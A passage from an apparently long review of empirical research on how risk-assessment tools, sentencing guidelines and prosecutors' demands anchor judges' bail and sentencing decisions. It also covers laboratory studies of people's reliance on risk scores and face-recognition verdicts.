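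Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning and found no significant change in errors of either type, overall or when they looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. They also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge did, partly because it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases while the unaided judge set it in 25%. A judge who moves a little toward advice that is no better than their own judgement shouldn't expect to improve, so the score's limited influence may have been fortunate in this case.

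### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure a risk tool's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. The AUC is more informative than the share of correct predictions, because where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

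Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect figures from earlier reviews. Six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. For tools that courts use at sentencing, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. An AUC of 0.7 means that if we pair each person who had the predicted outcome with each person who didn't, the tool ranks the wrong person as riskier in about three out of ten pairs.

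A score like this can separate groups quite well and still predict little about an individual. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found both in Virginia. Among people who avoided jail, the tenth with the highest scores had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher than the tenth with the lowest. Yet the scores explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended. A judge who gives such a score only modest weight may be acting reasonably, especially if they already know the criminal record that goes into it.

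### Virginia and the empty box

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened the terms of violent offenders. *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing tools, explains that the state adopted risk assessment to offset the cost of these changes by keeping more nonviolent offenders out of prison. From July 2002, officials across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. If the score fell below a cutoff, the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders in this way.

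Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation, and checks of age, criminal record and offence supported this. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly affected decisions, although only 44% of all those who received it avoided incarceration.

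They then estimated the total effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for ineligible ones over the same years. Neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence of eligible defendants changed, apparently because judges treated an empty box as advice too. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth, even though the state had designed the tool only to make sentences more lenient.

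The risk score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the guideline range, and people just above the first cutoff did receive longer sentences. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as several judges had told them, that a low score gave judges political cover, since a judge could point to it if a released offender committed another crime.

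The reshuffling of nonviolent offenders should have reduced crime if it put riskier people in prison. Reoffending did not measurably fall, and the version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety. Expectations had been high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which letting an algorithm make bail decisions cut crime by up to 24.7%.

### When judges want something else

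Age partly explains Virginia's disappointing results. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, more than the nine points added for five or more previous spells in jail or prison. Judges partly offset this: among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid incarceration. The tool still raised young defendants' incarceration rate by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

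Judges probably knew that young people reoffend more often but thought them less blameworthy. A researcher who assumed that judges care only about reoffending would count this leniency as a series of prediction errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem. When a decision serves several aims, researchers can't infer from it what the judge predicted. The law allows judges to pursue several aims at sentencing. *Assessing Risk* describes an influential theory, Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", in which the seriousness of the crime sets the maximum punishment and risk can affect the sentence only below that maximum.

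Override rates can't show whether a risk score anchored a judge's estimate of risk. A judge who sees a high score for a 19-year-old and orders probation may have resisted the anchor. Or the score may have greatly raised the judge's estimate without changing the judge's view that a teenager belongs at home.

Some departures look less principled. Among the highest-risk defendants, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones with similar scores and guideline sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but in the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

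The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it could have been due to chance. The share of low-risk defendants who avoided incarceration gradually fell from 45–50% to 35–40%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that either the effects of novelty and training wore off or judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. One Virginia judge, asked about risk scores, compared them to psychics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline as evidence against automation bias, which people often expect to grow as users get comfortable with a machine.

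### A second study of Virginia

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises a study with much more favourable headline results. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions in Virginia and found that the tool's recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. Jail terms were almost a month shorter for people with a recommendation.

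This doesn't necessarily contradict Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that people with a recommendation fared better than similar people without one. The disagreement is about what would have happened if the tool had never existed. Suppose that before the tool judges spare 300 of 1,000 defendants, at the same rate of 30% whatever their risk. The tool then recommends leniency for 400 of them. Judges now spare 36% of those 400 and 26% of the other 600:

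$$0.36 \times 400 + 0.26 \times 600 = 144 + 156 = 300$$

A recommendation appears to raise the chance of leniency by ten percentage points, yet the same number of people go to jail as before. Ho's results measure a recommendation's effect on low-risk people who receive one, while Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimate also includes people who are worse off because they don't receive one.

The studies also cover different defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimate includes everyone who seemed eligible, although officials completed the form for only about 70% of them. Ho studied cases that the tool had scored. If the tool had some net effect, including unscored cases would make it look smaller.

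Ho concludes that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending, but the claim about reoffending is less convincing. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14% of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% if the judge chose incarceration. Judges chose whom to jail against the tool's advice, and they may have spotted risks that the tool missed. The gap could also mean that jail makes people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this at the cutoff. People just above it, who got longer sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

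Both studies found that race affected how judges used the tool. Ho reports that judges disproportionately denied alternative sentences to Black offenders whom the tool had rated as low-risk, and that these offenders' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In a policy brief about Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of risk tools depend on how judges use them. Kentucky's experience suggests that the effects also depend on the action the tool recommends.

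*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, with data on about 131,000 cases. Before June 2011, a judge deciding bail over the telephone could hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. The method for calculating the risk level did not change.

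Once judges received a recommendation based on a risk level they already knew, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. If judges had used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before, so part of the increase may come from the risk level itself rather than the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

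This is the strongest field evidence against the idea that judges go their own way. But even after the rise from 31% to about 46%, judges overrode the law's advice against money bail in more than half of the cases where it applied. Anyone looking only at the override rate would have wrongly concluded that Kentucky's judges were ignoring the advice.

The average changed in Kentucky but not in Dane County, partly because the advice differed in direction. Dane County's tool recommended more severity in some cases and more leniency in others, so its effects cancelled out. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, which judges were granting in about a third of cases at the time, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

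Albright thinks the recommendation worked because a judge who follows the legislature's advice can share the blame if a defendant reoffends. That fits the political cover that Virginia's judges described, but other explanations are possible. Judges now had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, even if "flight risk" was enough, so leniency had become something like a default. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, and the recommendation may also have acted as an anchor. The study shows that the recommendation changed decisions, but it doesn't establish which of these mechanisms was responsible.

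### Which judges gain by overriding

Frequent overrides would be reassuring if judges knew when to make them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city whose bail judges had used a risk tool for years. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, which reduces the omitted-payoff problem. The study compared a judge who released 75% of defendants, for example, with a hypothetical rule that released the 75% with the lowest scores. Differences in misconduct would then reflect skill at choosing whom to release rather than leniency.

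To estimate misconduct under the imaginary rule, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges in the city received cases more or less at random, and some released more people than others. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 12%. Extending this trend gives an estimate of 14% for a judge who releases everyone. The method assumes the trend continues, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

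"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so some judges know things that a score leaves out.

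The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant committed a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

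These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and so recommended it needlessly more often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removes differences in strictness, and compared only how well judge and tool rank defendants. A tool can rank people better than most judges and still give poor advice if its cutoff is too low.

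Judges in the same system also vary widely in how often they accept advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in reoffending. This suggests that the stricter judges were jailing many people unnecessarily. The other judges may not have been persuaded by the tool, because a lenient judge will agree with most recommendations to release even if the tool has no influence.

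### Whether newer tools would change the picture

Almost all of this evidence comes from American courts and simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that most risk tools in use add up points on a checklist, using statistical methods much older than modern machine learning. They found only one working system built on more advanced methods, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They warn that the small effects seen so far may be due to these particular technologies.

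A more sophisticated model may not help much if it uses the same facts. Stevenson and Doleac built one for Virginia, and it sorted defendants about as well as the old worksheet. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi expect more from tools that can use unstructured material such as clinical reports, which language models could in theory process. Virginia's worksheet ranked offenders but gave no probability or account of the individual case, which is probably why judges lost interest. They might keep consulting a tool that gave them new information about the defendant, and its influence could then grow with experience instead of fading.

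Kentucky's results are a reason not to assume that judges will disregard a new tool. After the state added one line of advice but left its checklist unchanged, lenient decisions rose by about half.

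## Do first numbers also shift real sentences?

In most of the sentencing experiments, people with legal training added between a third and half of a month to the sentence for every extra month that one side demanded, but they weren't sentencing real defendants. If any first number influences judges, a similar effect should appear in real sentences after a full hearing. If people move toward a number because they find it informative, real judges should follow informative numbers and ignore the rest. If judges decide independently, the number should have little effect.

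Laboratory findings about legal numbers don't always carry over to courts. Engel mentions that untrained people in experiments were inconsistent when they turned their opinion of a case into a sum of punitive damages, but data from actual cases did not show the same effect.

### Why demands and sentences rise together

Bystranowski and colleagues list six observational studies of legal decisions and treat them as support for the experiments. But finding longer sentences after higher demands in court records doesn't by itself show that the demands influenced the judges, because a brutal assault leads to both a high demand and a long sentence even if the judge ignores the demand.

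A small model shows how misleading the records can be. Let q be the term, in months, that an average lawyer would think a case deserved. The prosecutor demands P, and the judge, who in this example ignores the demand completely, gives S. Each departs from q for personal reasons, u and v, which are unrelated to each other and to the case:

$$P = q + u, \qquad S = q + v$$

A researcher who fits a straight line to the demands and sentences will find a slope of

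$$\frac{\text{Cov}(S,P)}{\text{Var}(P)} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

If q has a standard deviation of 20 months and u has one of 15, the slope is 400/625, or 0.64. The judge seems to add 0.64 months to the sentence for each extra month demanded, although the demand has no effect.

Researchers usually adjust for recorded facts, such as a confession or a previous conviction. But a database leaves out much of what makes one robbery worse than another. If the recorded facts account for three quarters of the variance in q, the remaining variance is 100, and the slope is still 100/325, or 0.31.

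Kim and Chae (2017), in *Anchoring Effect of the Prosecutor's Demand on Sentence*, found exactly this slope in 2,733 Korean sex-crime cases from 2009 to 2011. They adjusted for 22 factors, including premeditation, confession and whether the victim wanted the offender punished. Prosecutors demanded 59 months on average, while judges gave 36 and exceeded the demand in fewer than 5% of cases. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, but it shows that the Korean figure could arise without any anchoring. The figure is also close to the index from the German experiments, so it could also reflect anchoring of the expected size.

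When Kim and Chae also adjusted for 28 types of sex crime, the slope rose to 0.46. This favours their interpretation, because if differences in seriousness were inflating the estimate, a better adjustment for seriousness should have lowered it. But the estimate is not very stable, since changing the controls raised it by half. Kim and Chae also concede that the influence may run the other way, because prosecutors may base their demands on the sentence they expect.

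Kim and Chae report that judges rely more on the prosecutor's demand in more serious cases. Each extra month demanded was associated with 0.25 extra months at the bottom of the range of sentences and 0.78 at the top. The researchers suggest that judges share responsibility with the prosecutor when the stakes are high. But their method, quantile regression, ranks each sentence by how long it is compared with others given for the same demand and recorded facts, so the top of the range doesn't necessarily contain the worst crimes. The same pattern would appear if judges gave a share of the prosecutor's demand and that share varied from about a quarter to about three quarters.

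Counting the sentences that exactly match the prosecutor's demand doesn't solve the problem either, because prosecutors and judges both favour round numbers. At least a fifth of the Korean sentences were exactly 30 months.

### Mistakes on Maryland's worksheets

To get around this problem, researchers need a number that varies for reasons unrelated to the case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used calculation errors from Maryland's circuit courts. Court professionals there fill in a worksheet that turns the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, which the judge is free to reject. In some cases, errors in the calculation produced the wrong recommendation.

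Suppose two men with the same criminal record commit the same robbery, and the correct sentencing range for both is four to eight years. Somebody filling in one man's worksheet reads the wrong row of a table and writes three to six. The two judges now see different numbers for equivalent cases. If this happens often enough, the average difference in sentences measures the effect of the number separately from the seriousness of the crime.

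Bushway and colleagues found that the recommendation directly affected sentences for violent and drug offences, even though it was only advisory. For violent offences, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly low but gave less weight to those that were mistakenly high. This asymmetry did not appear for drug and property offences, which are simpler and more common.

If the number affected judges automatically, it should have moved sentences both up and down. Judges may look harder at a recommendation that seems too severe, or they may have already wanted to be lenient and used the mistakenly low recommendation to justify it, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with low risk scores. Kim and Chae describe an experiment that may show a similar asymmetry. Judges in the Korean city of Daejeon gave sentences about 15 months below the usual 57 months after a demand of two years,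 but gave only about 60 months after a demand of ten years.

The design depends on the errors being accidental. Bushway and colleagues think they were, and it supports their view that people who had completed more worksheets made fewer errors and that common offences produced fewer errors than rare ones. But this also means that errors cluster in unusual cases, where judges may have less idea of the normal sentence and so rely more on the recommendation. Some of the errors that lowered the recommendation may also have been deliberate. A prosecutor who had agreed to a lenient outcome could have adjusted the worksheet to match, and the judge could have approved that outcome for the same reasons the prosecutor did.

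Even if every error was accidental, the judges had good reason to think the worksheet was right, much like the online workers whom Rastogi and colleagues told that the AI was 85% accurate. The Maryland study is therefore strong evidence that a wrong number can change a real sentence, but weak evidence that the judge's bias is the cause.

The mistakes had less effect on how long people spent in prison. Bushway and colleagues found that parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence. States that have abolished parole, such as Virginia, lack that second check.

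### The days after a murder sentence

In experiments on case order, judges gave longer sentences for a minor offence after sentencing a manslaughter. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, studied a close real-world counterpart in Cook County, Illinois, using 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges between 2011 and 2022. He compared judges who had just sentenced a first-degree murderer with colleagues in the same courthouse who hadn't, adjusting for the charge and the defendant's age, sex and race.

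Before the murder sentencing, the two groups' sentences were less than five days apart on average. In the ten days afterwards, the judge who had sentenced the murderer gave other defendants 97 days more, or 13% of the average sentence of 756 days. Over the next three months the difference averaged 37 days. About 6% of defendants come before a judge who has sentenced a murderer in the previous ten days, so the average sentence across the county rises by only about six days, although the effect on those defendants is much larger.

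Srinivasan counts probation as a prison term of zero, and 44% of the sentences involved no prison. The extra 97 days may therefore reflect both longer prison terms and prison for some people who would otherwise have got probation.

As a response to a number, the effect is small. First-degree murder in Illinois carries at least 20 years, or 7,300 days, so the anchoring index is at most

$$\frac{97}{7300 - 756} \approx 0.015$$

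The same calculation for the lesser offences in the case-order experiments gives 0.03 to 0.10, in the same direction. The effect could have gone the other way, with an ordinary burglary seeming mild after a murder. Srinivasan cites a laboratory experiment that found such a contrast effect, and a study in which real asylum judges tended to lean away from their previous decision.

But a judge in a murder case is exposed to much more than a number, including the evidence and perhaps photographs and the victim's family. Srinivasan therefore calls the effect "anchoring-like" and tries to narrow down its cause. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. It was also 211 days larger for serious felonies than for lesser ones, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A numerical anchor alone can't easily explain the first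 result, because the length of a murderer's sentence carries no information about race. Srinivasan thinks judges punish defendants more heavily when they bring the murderer to mind, which is a salience effect, where whatever stands out in memory gets too much weight. Selective accessibility would also fit if the murder made certain facts about later defendants easier to notice.

Emotion could still explain the effect. Srinivasan argues against it because the effect takes about 40 days to fade, longer than a mood usually lasts, and because these judges deal with violent crime all the time. But a later case could revive a judge's anger or fear. The fading is evidence against the idea that the judge has learned something lasting about crime. Whatever its cause, the effect adds to an existing inequality. About three quarters of those convicted of first-degree murder in the county are Black, and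 the increase was 131 days larger for Black defendants than for others. The usual gap between similar Black and non-Black defendants is 142 days.

The main threat to the result is scheduling. A judge who expects a demanding murder sentencing might put off other difficult cases until it is over. This is harder to do because lawyers and judges usually agree on dates weeks or months ahead. Still, serious felonies were about two percentage points more common in the ten days after a murder sentencing. Srinivasan adjusts for the class of felony but admits that he can't rule out differences within a class.

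The estimate is also probably less certain than it looks. Srinivasan treats each sentence as independent because cases reach judges more or less at random. But a murder affects everyone the judge sentences over the following days, and so does anything else that happens to the judge in that period, so those sentences are not independent. Grouping sentences by judge and period when calculating the margin of error would make it wider.

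### Guidelines without the force of law

In 2005 the US Supreme Court turned the federal sentencing guidelines from binding rules into advice. If the guidelines' ranges had influenced judges only because the law required it, sentences should have moved away from them. A legal article quoted in *judicial discretion lit review*, a compilation from Washington State's Sentencing Guidelines Commission, reports that the average federal sentence hardly changed and attributes this mainly to anchoring. But judges who had used the ranges for years may have come to agree with them, and appeal courts still treated them as important. An unchanged average can also hide changes in opposite directions, as it did for bail decisions in Dane County.

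State guidelines offer the opposite comparison, because some states introduced ranges where judges previously had none. According to *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, both voluntary ranges and those that judges must normally follow can help shorten sentences and reduce differences between judges. A voluntary range has little legal force, so its effect is harder to explain as judges following the law. But judges still learn from it what a commission thinks a crime deserves, and a state that adopts one may already have been moving toward shorter sentences.

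Most court data lack a group of judges who saw no number. Merchant (2025), in *A World Without Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, found such a group in federal cases under §2X5.1, where judges sentence without reference to guidelines. Merchant compares these sentences with guideline sentences for the same offences and types of offender. This is closer to an experiment's control group than anything in the Korean data. But a difference between the two groups could reflect the policy built into the guidelines as well as anchoring on a number, and nobody assigned the cases at random.

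### What a hearing adds

Critics of the experiments can point to courtroom safeguards that a paper case lacks, such as both sides arguing before the judge. Engel describes an early experiment in which researchers deliberately biased people against one party. Those people became less biased under an adversarial procedure, in which each side presented its own case, than under one led by the court. The benefit is less clear for numbers, since the law students tested by Imhoff and Nickolaus moved toward both sides' demands.

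Appeals mostly catch extreme sentences. In Cook County, a Class 1 felony carries 5 to 15 years, and an extra 97 days will rarely take a sentence outside that range. Appeal judges also know the original sentence before they decide whether it was too long, so it could anchor them too.

Rachlinski and colleagues list ethics codes, the appointment process, elections and guidelines as other ways society tries to keep judges consistent. Most of these address prejudice and partisanship, and a judge could satisfy all of them and still choose a longer sentence because of a number heard that morning. Guidelines limit the effect of such numbers by narrowing the range of possible sentences, which is why Kim and Chae recommend clearer ones. But Maryland's experience shows that a guideline can itself introduce an error.

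Panels of judges may do better. Engel reports an experiment in which panels made fewer mistakes than individual judges, even when the researchers merely combined their votes. But if seeing the same demand has shifted all the members in the same way, combining their votes can't remove that shift.

Judges may lack the time to use these safeguards. If all 56 judges in Srinivasan's data had served throughout the period, each would have passed about 180 of these sentences a year, on top of trials and other hearings. Time pressure had almost no effect on anchoring in the experiments by Röseler and colleagues, but those were short estimation tasks, and a hurried judge may also skip the evidence that would have shown a number to be wrong. In Maryland, a judge with more time could have checked the worksheet.

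### A test with real defendants

None of these court studies isolates the effect of a number that gives the judge no information. That would take a randomised trial, which is open to the objection that giving real defendants different anchors is unethical. Engel adds that people judge the law by how courts treat them, so an experiment that seemed arbitrary could make them less willing to obey the law. An authority that agrees to a trial may also lose interest before researchers have enough cases.

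A trial could avoid the ethical problem by changing only how judges receive true information. If the correct range is 30 to 60 months, half of the worksheets, chosen at random, could give it as "30 to 60" and the other half as "60 to 30". Every judge would have the same facts, range and legal duties, so a difference in average sentences could only come from which number the judge read first. Courts could also randomize the order of each day's sentencing list, which would test the effect of the previous case without the scheduling problem in Cook County.

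The trial would need about 2,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-month difference, because sentences in the Korean data had a standard deviation of 28 months. Adjusting for the facts of each case would reduce that number. Several courts could supply 2,800 cases within a few years, and the Dane County trial shows that a court will sometimes agree to randomisation.

Reversing the order of the same range is a weak anchor, so finding no difference would not prove that a prosecutor's demand has no effect. A second part of the experiment could test demands directly. In half of the cases, prosecutors would give their usual figure before the judge wrote down a provisional sentence, and in the other half they would give it afterwards. All the judges would hear the figure before deciding the final sentence. Comparing the provisional sentences would show how far the demand moves a judge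 who has heard the whole case, and comparing the final ones would show whether writing down a number before hearing the demand reduces its effect.

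## Does an algorithm's output pull people as an arbitrary number does?

Court records rarely show how much a number influenced a judge, because the number usually reflects facts of the case that also influence the judge. In a laboratory, researchers can show people the same defendant with different risk scores, or withhold the score from some of them. The results suggest that a score shifts laypeople's estimates about as much as a prosecutor's demand shifts a sentence, and perhaps more. It changes their yes-or-no answers much less.

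Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021. The participants were mainly online workers who judged defendants from a few lines of text, and the algorithms were conventional risk models rather than language models.

### How a score can move answers without improving them

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments whose results seem to conflict. Both used profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw the score together with the profile, without first making their own estimate.

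In the first experiment, 75 people chosen at random saw the real scores and another 75 saw none. Those without scores correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 54.2% of the time, and those with scores 51.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, one group saw each score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, as far as the scale allowed. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second at 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 0.57. The group averages differ by 2.08 points and the two versions of a score by up to six, which implies only that the index was at least 0.35.

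Both results can be true because the first experiment measured accuracy and the second measured movement. Suppose someone would rate one defendant 4 and another 6, and the tool scores them 6 and 4. If the person moves halfway toward the tool's scores, both ratings become 5. Each rating has changed by a point, but the average is the same, and accuracy improves only if the tool was closer to the truth. In the second experiment, the researchers shifted all of a group's scores in the same direction, so the average rating moved too.

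That doesn't explain everything, because COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so people who moved toward it should have become more accurate. Perhaps they changed their risk ratings but not their yes-or-no predictions, which the researchers used to measure accuracy.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports an experiment with 531 Mechanical Turk workers, who estimated the chance that an offender from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years and predicted whether the offender had been. About half of them, chosen at random, answered before seeing the tool's real score and could then revise their answers. On average, these workers moved their estimates 37% of the way toward the score, but the share of their yes-or-no predictions that conflicted with the tool's fell only from 38.3% to 34.6%.

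Many participants predicted a rearrest even when they thought it unlikely. They did so in about a quarter of the cases where they had put the risk below 50%. A score of 30% might therefore lower someone's estimate from 55% to 46% without changing their prediction that the person would be rearrested.

### What a 7% change means

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked only for yes-or-no predictions. Their 103 participants were Americans recruited online, about three quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. Each predicted whether 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend. After each prediction, they saw a computer program's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them the program was right 68% of the time. The evidence comes from comparing each person's answers before and after the advice, because the researchers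 didn't vary the program's answers at random.

Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this result as evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect in the laboratory. But participants already agreed with the program in 72% of cases, so following its advice every time would have changed only 28% of their predictions. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%.

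Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that advice had more effect when the program predicted no new offence. But participants disagreed with that prediction far more often, so they had more chances to switch. Seeing the advice reduced disagreements by 18% when the program predicted no new offence (from 1,149 to 939) and by 26% when it predicted one (from 309 to 229). If anything, people found it harder to reject a prediction that somebody would reoffend.

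In follow-up studies, participants did not rely more on the program after learning the true outcome of every case, or when the researchers paid them for correct answers. They did rely on it more when paid to follow its advice. Each group had only 20 people, so the studies could have missed moderate effects.

### When the pull depends on who the defendant is

A number from a die has nothing to do with the defendant. A risk score does, and people may take it more seriously for some defendants than for others. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 Mechanical Turk workers, who estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. A random group saw the tool's real score beside each profile, and the others saw only the profile. Nobody gave an estimate before seeing the score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated

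$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{average estimate with score} - \text{average estimate without}}{\text{score} - \text{average estimate without}}$$

This measure is the anchoring index with a control group, and it averaged 0.61. Seeing the score also made people more accurate. Among defendants who caused no trouble, the share they wrongly classed as risky fell from 17.7% without the score to 14.8% with it, though the tool alone had a lower rate of 10.1%.

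When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, it had almost the same influence for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be very small. A higher score raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants.

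Part of the reason seems to be that people counted prior convictions twice. A high score influenced them more when the defendant had many prior convictions, even though the tool had already factored those into the score. Black defendants had more prior convictions on average.

Results since then have been mixed. Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, again found a racial gap in a study of 1,156 workers, but its size was very different. When a plain score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues found no such gap. Their tool took race into account, because versions without it overestimated white offenders' risk relative to black offenders'. It isn't clear whether this explains the different result.

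### A judge and an AI that disagree

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether people follow an AI more than a judge. The study took place in Japan, where members of the public sit with professional judges and help to decide sentences. In two online experiments, 1,735 and 1,731 adults read about a murder and then read recommendations from a judge and an AI. One of the two, chosen at random, recommended prison, and the other recommended a suspended sentence. Participants gave their own answer only after reading both recommendations, on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

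It made no reliable difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. The facts of the case mattered much more. In the first experiment, the average answer was 3.43 when a wife had killed a violent husband and 5.20 when she had killed a chronically ill husband she was fed up with.

Watamura and colleagues suggest that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but they may also have ignored both. Suppose that the judge's recommendation moves answers by J points in the direction it favours, and the AI's by A points. The two groups then differ by

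$$(\text{own view} + J - A) - (\text{own view} - J + A) = 2(J - A)$$

This is zero if both recommendations move people by two points or if neither moves them. Groups in which the judge and the AI agreed would have distinguished between these possibilities.

A rough calculation from the published statistics rules out a preference for one source over the other much larger than half a point on the eight-point scale. This applies to fairly careful readers, since the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing at least one question about the facts of the case, leaving 787 and 860 people in the two experiments.

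In other comparisons, people gave more weight to human advice. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which people followed sentencing requests from both an AI and human experts, but gave more weight to the experts when they wanted a heavier sentence. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite another in which advice labelled as statistical had a much smaller effect than advice labelled as human. These results give little sign that people find a number more compelling because it comes from a machine, so automation bias is a less likely explanation for the influence of risk scores.

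### A face-recognition verdict

When police search for a face, the system's output may be a verdict instead of a score. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) explains how systems produce one. The software turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and measures the similarity of two faces, usually as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

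$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The system reports a match if the similarity is above a preset threshold. If the threshold were 0.60, pairs with similarities of 0.61 and 0.95 would both count as matches. A reviewer who sees only that both matched can't tell that the first was borderline.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave people verdicts of this kind from a simulated system. The verdicts improved people's performance, but they consistently did worse than the system alone would have. In one test, the system made mistakes only on pairs that people usually found easy (accuracy above 89%). Participants still often failed to correct these mistakes, and they also overruled many correct verdicts. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, mention an earlier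 study in which people's accuracy fell when the algorithm was wrong.

The uncorrected mistakes are more worrying than most results with risk scores. Nobody can see from a profile whether a defendant will reoffend, so following a wrong score is often excusable. Here reviewers could see both faces, and most people could have judged them correctly without help. This fits the definition of automation bias, though a colleague's wrong verdict might have misled reviewers as much. Reviewers also rejected some correct verdicts, so they weren't simply deferring.

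### Changing the cutoff as well as the estimate

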